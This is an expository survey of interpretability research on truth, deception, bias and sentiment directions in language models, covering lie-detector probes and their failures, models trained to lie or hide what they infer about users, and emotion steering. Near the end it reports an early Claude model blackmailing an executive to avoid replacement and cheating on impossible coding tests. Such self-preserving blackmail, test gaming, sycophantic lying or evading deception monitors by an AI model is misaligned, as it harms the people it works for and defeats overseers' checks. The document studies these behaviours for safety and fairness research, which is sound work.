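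Orgad and colleagues suggest that an edit should beat prompting and fine-tuning, work across settings and leave other abilities intact. On this evidence, Nguyen and Tan's edit beats prompting but fails in new settings, and the edit for patient notes does not beat a prompt. Race should not affect hiring decisions, so a blind decision is still the right target there. The evidence doesn't favour any one method of reaching it, and the methods compared should include fine-tuning a model to treat matched applicants alike.

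A legal assistant that is blind to race fails whenever the law distinguishes between groups, so the test should include questions where the law does this and questions where it doesn't. A diagnostic tool should be tested on whether including race makes its predictions more accurate for Black patients, judged by who later turns out to have the condition. Past treatment is a poor substitute for that outcome. For example, doctors have been less likely to offer Black patients pain medication for comparable pain, so a model trained on their prescriptions could use race to predict what doctors prescribe and still leave patients in pain.

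## Truth: a lie detector, or a question of whose truth

The SHIFT experiment used gender as a stand-in for signals that worry alignment researchers more. A truth direction would address their concerns more directly. If an overseer could tell from a model's activations whether the model represents its own answer as true, the overseer could catch lies that no human rater would notice. Researchers have found several candidate directions since 2022 but still disagree about what those directions measure.

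### Searching for truth without labels

Most probes learn from labelled examples, but people can't label answers they can't check. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) therefore uses logic in place of labels. Either a statement or its negation is true, but not both, so a truth probe should give them probabilities that add up to 1. Burns and colleagues expected few other features of a text to behave this way.

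They took yes-no questions, such as "Are cats mammals?", and wrote each one out twice, once with the answer "Yes" (x⁺) and once with "No" (x⁻). From each "Yes" activation they subtracted the average "Yes" activation, and they did the same for "No", so that the probe could not simply detect the last word. They then trained a linear probe p to minimise this loss over n questions:

L = (1/n) × Σ { [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + [min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))]² }

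The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. The second penalises probabilities near 0.5, since a probe could otherwise output 0.5 for everything. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0 + 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.1 give only 0 + 0.01. The formula doesn't use the correct answers. Swapping the two probabilities doesn't change the loss, so the method sorts statements into two groups without showing which group is true. Burns and colleagues scored it using whichever labelling of the groups gave the higher accuracy.

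Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the probe was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. One model, UnifiedQA, gave a more hopeful result. When the prompt began with wrongly answered questions, the model's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The activations seemed to contain better answers than the model gave. Burns and colleagues noted, though, that correctly answered questions in the same place had a similar effect, so the model's accuracy may have fallen because the prompt was unusual and not because it contained errors. They hoped that such methods would one day expose an AI that had learned to lie, for example in the board game Diplomacy, but they did not test a model that was lying.

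Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, went from reading truth to steering towards it. They took their labels from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a common misconception, and trained a probe on each attention head (a component that brings in information from other tokens). The best probe told true answers from false ones 83.3% of the time. In Meta's LLaMA 7B, the accuracy of probes was 40 percentage points higher than that of the model's own answers. The researchers then picked the heads with the best probes and added

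α × σ × θ

to each one's output at every token, where θ is the truth direction for that head, σ is the standard deviation of its activations along θ, and α sets the strength. In Alpaca, a chatbot built on LLaMA, this raised the share of truthful answers from 32.5% to 65.1%. A model can also be truthful by replying "I have no comment", and stronger steering did make the answers less helpful.

Both studies suggested that models contain correct information that they don't give to users. That encouraged people who worried that training on human ratings teaches models to please raters, because the correct information might remain in the model.

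### Does the probe follow truth or its labels?

The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, doubted that these probes measured anything like belief. They rebuilt probes that Azaria and Mitchell had trained on labelled statements about topics such as animals, cities and companies. The rebuilt probes were right 81% to 83% of the time on scientific facts, but only 37% to 41% of the time on negated versions of those facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", which is worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts only to 53% to 60%.

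Burns and colleagues' method did no better on simple sentences, with accuracies of 50% to 57%. Its probe usually detected whether a sentence contained the word "not". In the model's last layer, the probe gave plain sentences an average probability of 0.968 and negated ones 0.035. These averages add up to almost exactly 1, so the loss was very low even though the probe was not detecting truth.

Better data might fix the problem with negation, but it would not resolve Levinstein and Herrmann's further objection. A probe learns to predict its labels, and researchers can label only statements whose truth is clear to them. Among such statements, the true ones are also the ones that are commonly believed, easy to verify online and acceptable to say in public. The probe might track any of these properties, or even "true or believed by most Westerners". Logic can't be used to distinguish them, because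 the probability that a claim is both true and commonly believed and the probability that it isn't also add up to 1.

They illustrate a separate problem with an uncle whose stock tips are always wrong. Someone can make excellent forecasts by reversing his tips, but those forecasts won't be what the uncle believes, since he still buys shares on his own tips. Similarly, a probe may extract accurate answers from information that the model uses differently or does not use at all. The gender and grammar examples showed the same gap between what can be read from a model and what the model uses.

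Levinstein and Herrmann's follow-up, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), calls it "a live hypothesis" that models represent whether some sentences are true. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin (2026) found that a single degree of belief, inferred from a model's outputs, predicted the model's responses to new prompts if the model was highly capable. This makes it more plausible that models have beliefs a probe could find, but it doesn't identify which direction in a model's activations represents them. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that Burns and colleagues' method assumes knowledge is the most prominent difference left within a pair after the difference between "Yes" and "No" is removed, and that this assumption may be false.

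Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, answered part of the criticism. They used simple, uncontroversial statements about cities, Spanish words and the sizes of numbers, with negated versions of many of them, and tested each probe on topics it had not been trained on. In the two larger Llama 2 models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers classified more than 95% of the statements about Spanish words correctly. They also trained probes to recognise likely text, which did badly overall at identifying true statements because a likely sentence may well be false. Among negated statements about Spanish words, the true ones tended to be less likely, with a correlation of −0.89 between truth and probability.

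They then tested whether the model uses the direction. They showed it two Spanish translations marked "TRUE" or "FALSE", followed by a new one to judge, and moved the activations along a direction learned from a different topic. The size of the move was the distance between the average false statement and the average true one. For false statements, the effect was

effect = (D_shifted − D_false) / (D_true − D_false)

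where D is the model's average probability for "TRUE" minus its average probability for "FALSE". An effect of 0 means that nothing changed, and 1 means that the model accepted false statements as readily as true ones. Suppose D is −0.8 for false statements, 0.6 for true ones and 0.39 for false ones after the shift. The effect is then 1.19 / 1.4 = 0.85.

Marks and Tegmark used the simple difference in averages to learn a direction from statements about cities and their negations. In the 13-billion-parameter model, this direction had an effect of 0.85 when used to make false statements look true and 0.97 when used to make true statements look false. A logistic regression probe trained on the same data classified the Spanish statements about equally well, but its direction had effects of only 0.33 and 0.52. Zou and colleagues had seen a similar gap with logistic regression in their work on utility.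 Awkwardly, a direction learned from likely and unlikely text also had an effect of 0.70 on false statements, perhaps because true translations are nearly always the likely ones.

These experiments are good evidence that models use a direction that closely follows truth on simple facts. But Marks and Tegmark deliberately chose uncontroversial statements, for which the truth is also what educated people believe. As they acknowledge, the experiments therefore cannot show whether the direction follows truth or common opinion.

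The way such a direction forms may make the ambiguity hard to avoid. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a very small model on text in which true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones, so telling the two apart helps to predict what comes next. The model first memorised individual facts and much later learned to separate true from false along a line. They also found supporting evidence in full-sized models. If large models learn truth this way, the direction presumably depends on which claims appear together in the training text. A falsehood that otherwise reliable writers keep repeating could end up on the true side.

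### Different lies, different directions

A lie detector has to work when a model has some reason to mislead, and results there depend heavily on the kind of lie. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B for five types of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one type worked well on the other four, but on sycophantic lies the probes had an AUC of about 0.55, barely above chance. To collect these lies, the researchers asked the model a science or mathematics question, then asked it again as a user who claimed expertise, such as a PhD in mathematics, and proposed an answer. They counted a lie when the model dropped its original answer to agree with the user.

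A single probe trained on all the data did well on every type of truth, so a general direction exists even though narrow training misses it. Ying and colleagues therefore propose a spectrum, with general and specialised truth directions in the same model. To separate them, they adapted the repeated removal method that Ravfogel's earlier team had developed for gender, removing the general directions and then training new probes on one type of truth at a time. Each new probe still worked on its own type but did little better than chance on the others. Steering along the specialised directions made the model more confident in correct answers, whereas steering along the general one made it slightly worse. The direction that detects the widest range of truths may therefore not be one the model relies on.

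Chat training seems to make sycophantic lies harder to catch. When Ying and colleagues trained probes on other types of truth and tested them on sycophantic lies, the AUC was 0.74 in the base model and 0.62 in the chat version.

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) compared 2,000 probes trained by giving a model the same facts under an instruction to be honest or to be deceptive. The wording of the two instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in how well the probes worked. Across ten deception datasets, the standard wording gave an average AUC of 0.689, and the best single alternative gave 0.721. Choosing the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results gave 0.797. They advise organisations to decide which kind of deception worries them and choose a probe for it. That is sensible for known threats, but it doesn't help an overseer who is worried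 about kinds of deception nobody has seen yet.

The information can still be present when a probe fails. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on lies told in role-play and tested it on three other datasets, where its AUC was 0.874, 0.706 and 0.606. Probes trained on those three datasets reached between 0.87 and 0.95. The first probe had learned a direction that did not transfer.

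Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, looked for better directions by having a model play honest characters, such as a whistleblower, and deceptive ones, such as a spin doctor. In two small models, probes restricted to the directions that separate these characters transferred better between most datasets. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, extended the method to larger models, where it beat ordinary probes on three of four models. But on lies about what a model knows, the new directions mostly responded to the wording. A direction built from characters who deny what they know flagged nearly every "I do not know", whether or not it was true. With the threshold set to flag 1% of honest answers, none of the six detectors in one comparison caught half of the lies on any model.

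Most of these tests tell a model to lie or pressure it to. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did You Lie?*, also trained models to lie. Three detectors that don't read the chain of thought had a median balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on lies and on honest answers) of 0.81 to 0.85 when the lying came from a prompt, but 0.50 to 0.65 when it came from training. A judge that read the chain of thought reached 0.82, but the researchers had used the chain of thought to confirm that the models knew their answers were false, which favours that judge. *Did You Lie?* distinguishes a weak hope, that lie detectors will be one useful tool among several, from a strong hope, that they will support confident claims about what an uncooperative model believes. The researchers think the strong hope is out of reach for current methods.

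Deception also doesn't require a false statement. In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) found that some open models reliably mislead without making one. A seller who truthfully says that a car has had one owner, but doesn't mention that it was in a crash, would pass a perfect truth probe.

### Truth or the prescribed answer

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that the training labels alone can make a truth probe score below chance on a deceptive model. Several studies have reported such scores, which are therefore not enough to show that the model has learned to hide the truth. Jayabahu's experiment is a game in which the prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report the bit truthfully to an ally and report the opposite to a rival.

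| Who asks | True bit | Prescribed answer | Same label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Ally | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Rival | 0 | 1 | No |
| Rival | 1 | 0 | No |

Suppose someone trains a probe only on the ally's questions, where the model is supposed to be honest. Each question then has the same label, 0 or 1, for truth as for the prescribed answer, so training a "truth probe" is the same calculation as training a "prescribed-answer probe". Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. The male professors and female nurses in the SHIFT experiment posed the same problem, because each biography's label was the same whether it stood for gender or profession.

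The rival's questions separate truth from the prescribed answer. Take one rival trial with a true bit of 1 and another with a true bit of 0. If the probe scores the first higher, it has ranked the pair correctly for truth and wrongly for the prescribed answer; if it scores the second higher, the reverse holds. The probe's two AUCs on rival trials must therefore add up to 1, so a very low AUC for truth means a very high AUC for the prescribed answer.

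Jayabahu used rewards to train Google's Gemma 2 9B until it lied to the rival every time. In the last layer, a probe trained on ally trials had an AUC of 0.006 for truth on rival trials. A probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations. The true bit was still in the activations, so it would have been wrong to conclude that the model had erased it.

Testing the probe on more honest answers does not reveal the problem. In a version of the game with Llama 3.1 8B, Jayabahu compared two probes that were both right on every honest answer in the test. On the same rival trials, one probe had an AUC of 0.986 for truth and the other had an AUC of 0.080.

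The positive result is narrower than a score of 1.000 suggests. The second Gemma probe also had about twice as many training examples, and Jayabahu did not test how much of its advantage came from separating the labels. The prompt states the bit, so the probe may be reading a stored copy of the prompt. In a harder version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. A probe trained on both kinds of trial stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, which is evidence against simple copying, but none of the models in that version lied reliably. When Jayabahu steered the reward-trained Gemma along the successful probe's direction, at most 2 answers in 1,000 became truthful. Jayabahu doesn't claim that aliasing explains the low scores in other studies.

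The remedy leaves an overseer with the original problem, because separating truth from the prescribed answer required labelled examples of the model lying. An overseer who suspects a model but has never caught it lying has no such examples.

### Near questions from fairness research

Few fairness researchers have written about truth directions. The topic has had no long debate like the one over the gender direction, and the community has no settled view on it. Questions that fairness researchers ask elsewhere still apply, beginning with who decides the labels. Blodgett and colleagues wanted researchers on bias to say whose norms they were applying, and truth datasets contain norms too.

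Some of these choices are easy to defend. Marks and Tegmark used statements such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", and when they adapted a more varied dataset, they kept only statements that the human labellers agreed on. Each TruthfulQA question has a reference answer supported by a trusted online source. Li and colleagues stress that the benchmark covers only one aspect of truth, avoiding common misconceptions.

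Ethical statements are a harder case. Ying and colleagues count a statement such as "I told the jury the correct information" as an ethical truth, and define the category as behaviour "generally recognized as ethical". Few people would dispute that telling a jury the truth is ethical, but whether many other acts are generally recognized as ethical depends on whom one asks. A probe trained on this category learns a group's moral judgments labelled as truth. Probes transfer well between the ethical and factual categories, which may mean that the model treats "right" and "correct" alike, or that both kinds of false statement sound odd in similar ways.

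Political bias is a more concrete reason for concern. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training, on popular truthfulness datasets. The resulting models tended to favour left-leaning statements. Existing reward models, trained on ordinary human preferences, showed the same bias, and it was stronger in the larger ones.

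Several explanations are possible. The datasets may contain political content, their true answers may share a style or vocabulary with left-leaning writing, or some left-leaning statements in the test may agree better with established facts. Fulay and colleagues treat the relationship between truth and political bias as an open question. Their experiment concerns reward models, so it doesn't show that truth directions lean politically. Someone could test that by taking pairs of opposing statements on political questions that facts can't settle, such as whether a country should value equality over liberty, and comparing their projections on a truth direction. A consistent difference between the two sides would be hard to attribute to truth.

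A model may also be less accurate for some users than for others. Marks and Tegmark cite a 2022 study by Perez and colleagues in which chatbots gave more false answers after reading a biography of a less educated user. The study comes from alignment research, where the result is an example of a model stating falsehoods it could have avoided. A fairness researcher would call it worse service for people who may have fewer ways to check the answer.

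To treat users differently in this way, a model has to represent something about them. Chen and colleagues (2024) showed that an open chatbot does in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*. They read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the model's activations during a conversation, displayed the readings beside the chat and let users change them. People who tried the dashboard appreciated seeing the readings, which helped them expose biased behaviour. Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg worked on both this dashboard and inference-time intervention, so the same researchers have read both truth and the user's identity from activations.

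Combining the two kinds of probe would help explain the unequal answers. Suppose a chatbot answers a question correctly for a user it represents as a graduate and incorrectly for one it represents as having left school early. If the truth probe gives the same reading in both conversations, the model represents the right answer both times but gives it to only one user. If the reading changes with the user, the model's representation of the facts depends on whom it is talking to, and a lie detector would not flag the wrong answer. Today's probes may be unreliable for this comparison, because Ying and colleagues' factual probes missed sycophantic lies, which also depend on who the user claims to be.

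Gender also appears in this research as something a model hides. Al Zami and colleagues and Cooney and colleagues both tested models trained to infer a user's gender, use it and deny knowing it. For lie detection, this is a convenient example of a hidden belief. But a real chatbot that did the same would be profiling its users without telling them, and the harm would begin before it lied. A dashboard like Chen and colleagues' could show users the inference without their having to catch the model in a denial.

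### When a model contradicts itself

Many alignment researchers would reply that they want a probe to show whether a model is contradicting what it represents as true, not to decide what is true. Al Zami and colleagues define a lie as a statement that the model believes to be false, and take its belief to be what it consistently asserts when nothing pressures it to lie. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) likewise measures honesty separately from accuracy.

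This definition removes much of the worry about whose truth. Many people will object if a model says that Columbus discovered America, but if the model represents the claim as true, it isn't lying and the probe shouldn't flag it. Similarly, a model that states its own political beliefs is honest whether they lean left or right, so using the probe doesn't require deciding who is right. But the probe also offers no protection against sincere prejudice. It wouldn't flag a model that represents speakers of African American English as less intelligent and says so.

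If researchers train the probe on human labels for facts, as a substitute for the model's beliefs, the probe may learn the labellers' opinions wherever the two differ. They will rarely differ on arithmetic, but on contested history or ethics the probe could flag a statement as a lie because it contradicts the labellers, even though it matches the model's beliefs. Aliasing makes this worse when the training data contain only approved answers, because the probe can't distinguish what the model believes from what the developer wants it to say. It may then flag a sincere answer as a lie because the developer wouldn't approve of it.

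Researchers can avoid human labels by using the model's own answers in a neutral setting, as Ying and colleagues did to identify sycophantic lies. But someone has to decide which setting is neutral. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that a model can respond to anything its prompt includes or omits, so no prompt can show what the model really thinks independent of context. If it answers differently in English and Turkish, or for a professor and a farm worker, treating one answer as its belief makes the other look like a lie. This problem should matter less as models improve, since *The MASK Benchmark* reports that larger models give consistent answers more often.

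Uneven errors are the other point of contact, and they arise even if everyone agrees on the facts. Suppose that a company sets its lie detector to flag 1% of honest answers. In this invented example, 90% of conversations are in English and the false alarm rate there is 0.5%, while in the remaining 10% it is 5.5%. The overall rate is

0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 5.5% = 1%

so the detector meets its target, yet people who use other languages have 10% of the conversations and 55% of the false alarms. If the company blocks or delays flagged answers, those people get a worse service, which is an allocational harm.

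The studies above report errors by dataset or kind of lie, so they can't show whether such gaps exist. The gaps are worth checking for because Al Zami and colleagues found directions that followed the wording of a denial, and Natarajan and colleagues describe earlier probes that flagged harmless fiction and role-play. A detector this sensitive to style might well react to dialect, or to the plain sentences a chatbot writes for someone still learning the language.

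Fairness researchers already know how to run this kind of test from Hofmann and colleagues' work on dialect. An auditor could ask a chatbot the same factual questions in African American English, Standard American English and several other languages, keep only the correct answers that the model also gives without pressure, and count how often the detector flags them as lies. The auditor should also count how often the detector flags real lies in each language, because a detector that seldom raises a false alarm in Turkish may be missing the lies there.

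## Sentiment: a neutral-looking representation that carries judgments about people

Companies routinely use software to sort reviews and customer messages into positive and negative. Representing this difference should also help a model predict text, and interpretability researchers have used sentiment as a convenient example of how models work. Whether a film review is favourable seems much less sensitive than whether an applicant is Black or a model is lying, but fairness researchers have found that sentiment software scores sentences differently depending on whose name is in them.

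### The sentiment neuron

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017), Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever of OpenAI trained a network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews, without labels showing which reviews were favourable. The network was an LSTM, an older design that reads text in order and keeps a running state, in this case 4,096 numbers called units. The researchers then used labelled examples to train a linear classifier on the final state, with a penalty that favours using few units. They noticed that the classifier relied mostly on one unit.

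A threshold on that single unit gave 92.30% accuracy on film reviews from IMDB, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units. The researchers also fixed the unit at 1 or −1 while the network generated reviews. At 1 it produced lines such as "Best hammock ever!", and at −1 lines such as "A waste of time and money." The negative reviews still sometimes contained favourable sentences, possibly because the training data had over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews.

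OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017) reports that the team was very surprised that predicting characters of text had led a model to learn sentiment, a concept people could recognise. Sentiment probably helps with prediction, because an angry customer's next sentence differs from a happy one's. The team expected other large networks trained this way to learn such concepts too.

Radford and colleagues also concluded that the unit held almost all of the network's information about sentiment. Donnelly and Roegiest, in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested this by removing the unit. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of one-sentence film reviews, a classifier scored 91.76% with all units, 91.87% without the sentiment neuron and 88.52% with that neuron alone. Sets of 100 random units usually scored higher than the neuron alone. These results are what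 one would expect if sentiment is a direction spread across many units. Adding the word "Wonderful" to the end of every review cut the accuracy of a classifier that used the final state to 52.17%, while one that used the average state over the whole review still scored 89.13%.

### Feelings stored in commas

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, looked for a sentiment direction in GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of open language models. They wrote simple film reviews from a template, changing only the adjective and verb, and used five methods to find the direction. In the first layer of the smallest GPT-2, the cosine similarity between any two of the five resulting directions was between 0.73 and 0.99. A direction fitted to 30 positive and 30 negative English adjectives also picked out emotional words in the opening of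 *Harry Potter* in French. It also responded to context. In "You never fail", the activation for "fail" moved from the negative side to the positive side in later layers.

To measure how much a model relies on the sentiment direction, Tigges and colleagues tested the largest Pythia model in their study on real film reviews that contained a comma and that the model had classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. Removing the direction from every token at every layer lowered accuracy to 62%. Guessing would score 50%, so the model lost 76% of its accuracy above chance. Removing random directions changed the results by less than 1%.

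When the researchers removed the direction only at commas, accuracy still fell by 18 points, nearly half of the full effect. A comma has no sentiment of its own, so the model must store a summary of the preceding words there. (OpenAI had noticed something similar in 2017. In a sentence about something that "got lost in the film", the neuron's value fell at "lost" and fell further at the end of the sentence.)

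In a second experiment, the model read short stories in which one character loves parties and another hates them, then completed a sentence about how one of them feels about an invitation. Altering the activations for the phrases about parties reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 38%, and altering only those for the commas after the phrases reduced it by 37%. When 22 tokens of irrelevant text followed each phrase, the full stops mattered slightly more than the phrases. The model also copied information about a character's feelings to the next mention of that character's name.

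Tigges and colleagues found these results encouraging because they had started from a concept people understand, located it with basic methods and a tiny dataset, and confirmed that the model uses it on real text. SERI MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, funded the work. The team's long-term goal was to help detect deception. They thought it "a bit naive" to expect a single deception direction but hoped their tools would transfer to deception.

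The evidence is weaker on real reviews than on the templates. When the researchers swapped the sentiment component between a positive and a negative review, the best method reversed 53.5% of a smaller Pythia model's answers, and the simple difference in averages reversed 17.4%. They also suspected that their direction might combine several more specific ones. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) investigates this possibility by comparing positive and negative descriptions of the same event across different uses of language.

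### Emily, Shaniqua and Mexican food

Three months after OpenAI announced the sentiment neuron, Robyn Speer published *How to make a racist AI without really trying* on the blog of ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge. Using ready-made GloVe word embeddings and a standard list of positive and negative words, Speer trained a linear classifier to tell the two apart. It correctly classified 95% of the words it had not been trained on. Speer then scored each sentence by averaging the scores of its words, with higher scores meaning more positive.

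| Sentence | Score |
|---|---|
| Let's go get Italian food | 2.04 |
| Let's go get Chinese food | 1.41 |
| Let's go get Mexican food | 0.39 |
| My name is Emily | 2.23 |
| My name is Heather | 1.40 |
| My name is Yvette | 0.98 |
| My name is Shaniqua | −0.47 |

Each sentence's score is an average over four words, and only the name differs, so the gap of 2.70 between Emily and Shaniqua means the names themselves differ by about 10.8. On the same scale, "totalitarian" scores −10.9. Speer had already seen the problem in practice, when an analysis of restaurant reviews gave Mexican restaurants lower scores for no good reason.

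Speer then compared names typical of four ethnic groups, using a statistic that divides the variation between groups by the variation within them. The statistic was 13.0 for GloVe and 15.6 for embeddings trained on Google News, but 3.8 for ConceptNet's embeddings, which include a debiasing step based on the work of Bolukbasi and colleagues. Accuracy on sentiment words also rose, to 97.5%, and Speer concluded that reducing racism involves no trade-off. However, ConceptNet's embeddings also draw on its database, which could account for the higher accuracy, so that conclusion needs a better comparison.

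Some critics replied that nobody doing serious machine learning builds classifiers this way. In a follow-up, *You weren't supposed to actually implement it, Google*, Speer pointed to Google's Perspective, which rates how toxic comments are. It gave higher scores to names such as "DeShawn". Google's team attributed this to how the system handles words outside its vocabulary. But typical White American names were all in the vocabulary, so the system was still biased, even if this explains how the bias arose.

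### Over two hundred systems

*Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2018) used a much broader sample. Fifty teams had entered 219 submissions in a competition to rate the emotions in tweets on a scale from 0 to 1. The organisers gave the teams a second test set of 8,640 simple sentences without revealing its purpose. One sentence was "The conversation with Amanda was heartbreaking", and another was the same sentence about Ebony. The table shows how many submissions gave consistently higher scores to sentences with one group's names.

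| What the system rates | Higher for African American names | Higher for European American names | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 28 | 7 | 11 |
| Fear | 29 | 12 | 5 |
| Sadness | 35 | 5 | 6 |
| Joy | 7 | 30 | 8 |
| Positive sentiment overall | 4 | 29 | 3 |

Gender also affected the scores, though less consistently. Of the 36 submissions that rated overall sentiment, 22 gave more positive scores to sentences about women and 9 to sentences about men. Sentences about men tended to score higher on fear.

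Most of the differences were small, averaging no more than 0.03, although changing one gendered word moved one system's score by 0.34. A lack of significant bias was not always a good sign. When the gender changed, the anger scores from submissions with no consistent gender bias changed by about 0.04 on average, roughly twice as much as scores from the biased submissions, but they rose about as often as they fell. Most of the submissions without significant bias also did poorly on real tweets.

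Kiritchenko and Mohammad give the example of a customer support system that puts an angry man's call ahead of an equally angry woman's. They did not test such a system, and they leave open whether a consistent difference of under 3% would matter in one.

### One calculation behind both findings

A small invented example connects Speer's names to the sentiment direction. Let u = (0.8, 0.6, 0) be the sentiment direction, and let a linear classifier score each word x as

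score(x) = 10 × (u · x)

Suppose that A = (0.4, 0.1, 0.6) is the average vector for one ethnic group's names and B = (0.1, 0.1, 0.2) is the average for another's. Their scores are

A: 10 × (0.32 + 0.06) = 3.8

B: 10 × (0.08 + 0.06) = 1.4

If the other three words in "My name is …" score 1 each, changing the name from A to B lowers the sentence's score from 1.7 to 1.1.

The difference between the groups, A − B = (0.3, 0, 0.4), has length 0.5, so the group direction is r = (0.6, 0, 0.8). Its cosine with u is 0.48. The gap in the word scores is therefore

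10 × 0.5 × 0.48 = 2.4

The three numbers are the classifier's sensitivity to sentiment, the distance between the groups, and the overlap between the two directions. The gap disappears only if one of them is zero. A researcher studying how the system detects sentiment would report u, while one auditing it for bias would report the 2.4, but both come from the same vectors.

The example also shows what different repairs would cost. Let "wonderful" have the vector (0.8, 0.6, 0).

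| Edit | Score of A | Score of B | Score of "wonderful" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.8 | 1.4 | 10 |
| Remove u from names only | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Remove r from every word | 0.3 | 0.3 | 7.7 |
| Remove u from every word | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing u from every word is like the experiment in which Pythia lost most of its ability to judge reviews. Removing the group direction, r, from every word weakens "wonderful" because part of that word's positive sentiment lies along r. Editing only the names avoids this damage, but someone has to list them, and "Grace" and "Joy" are also ordinary words.

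The arithmetic fits Speer's classifier exactly because it is linear. Many of the competition systems were more complicated, and some of their bias came from sources other than the embeddings. Kiritchenko and Mohammad's baseline, which used no embeddings and learned only from the words in the training tweets, also showed small biases.

Context also affects the sentiment a language model represents at a name. After a statement that John hates parties, a model should represent something negative at the next "John", as Pythia did. A sentiment component on a name is evidence of prejudice only if it changes with the name while the rest of the text stays the same.

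### Emotions that change what a model does

Recent experiments connect emotion directions to more than the tone of a review. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions. They compared the average activations for these stories to get a vector for each emotion. The vectors varied most along an axis from negative to positive, which correlated with people's ratings of how pleasant the emotions are (r = 0.81).

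Steering with these vectors affected the model's choices. In one test, Claude played an email assistant that learned it was about to be replaced and that the executive responsible was having an affair. An early version of the model blackmailed the executive 22% of the time. Steering towards "desperate" raised the rate to 72%, and steering towards "calm" lowered it to zero. In programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass, the model cheated about 5% of the time when steered strongly against "desperate" and about 70% of the time when steered strongly towards it, sometimes with no sign of emotion in its written reasoning. Steering towards "loving" made the model more sycophantic.

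A single scale from bad to good cannot explain all of this, because steering towards either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail. Results from smaller models are also mixed. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that steering shifted the target emotion as expected in all nine models tested. In *Under Pressure* (2026), a "pressure" vector made a 2-billion-parameter model more likely to take shortcuts and a 0.8-billion-parameter model less likely to, but that test had only four prompts.

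Anthropic's summary, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), suggests monitoring these vectors for early signs of misbehaviour. A fairness researcher could also use them to test whether a customer's name moves a model slightly towards "hostile" or "loving". If it does, the model might treat that customer differently, which would matter more than a change in a sentiment score. The main experiments vary the emotion and not the person, so they don't show whether names have such an effect or how large it would be.

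"Gay", a word for a social group, is among the five tokens that the "angry" vector makes least likely. That could reflect the word's older meaning, "cheerful", or the way people write about gay people, but a list of tokens can't show which.

### "We" and "they"

Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Localized, unstable, and entangled*, come closer to linking sentiment with social groups inside a model. They gave two GPT-2 and two Llama models matched prompts that presented a group as "we" or as "they", and scored the continuations with a list of words that people had rated for happiness. All four models wrote more positively about "we". The gap was largest in Llama-2 7B, which averaged 0.228 for "we" and 0.119 for "they". The researchers note that favouring one's own group doesn't necessarily mean hostility towards others.

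They then estimated how much each connection between parts of the network contributed to the difference. Disrupting the top 1% of connections in Llama-3 8B reduced the measured bias by 35.6%, compared with 9.9% for the same number of random connections. Disrupting the top connections also badly damaged the model's general language ability, which may explain some of the reduction. The connections behind positive text about "we" and negative text about "they" overlapped by 76% in the smallest model but by only 33% in Llama-3 8B. A single hostility direction therefore seems unlikely to account for both, although the experiment examined connections rather than directions.

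### The overlap nobody seems to have measured

No published study appears to report the angle between a sentiment direction and a race or gender direction in the activations of a current leading model. *Understanding the Self-Reflection Mechanisms of LLMs through Biased Attitude Associations* (2026) comes closest. It projects a model's representations onto an unpleasant-to-pleasant direction and measures how much the projection changes with the demographic group. In the worked example, that change corresponds to the gap between A and B along u.

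Other researchers measure group differences in what models write. *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (2025) uses word associations to compare the positive and negative biases of models and people towards social groups. *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 405B was worse at recognising emotions from the perspective of Black, female or poor people than from that of majority groups. Either result could occur even if the two directions did not overlap.

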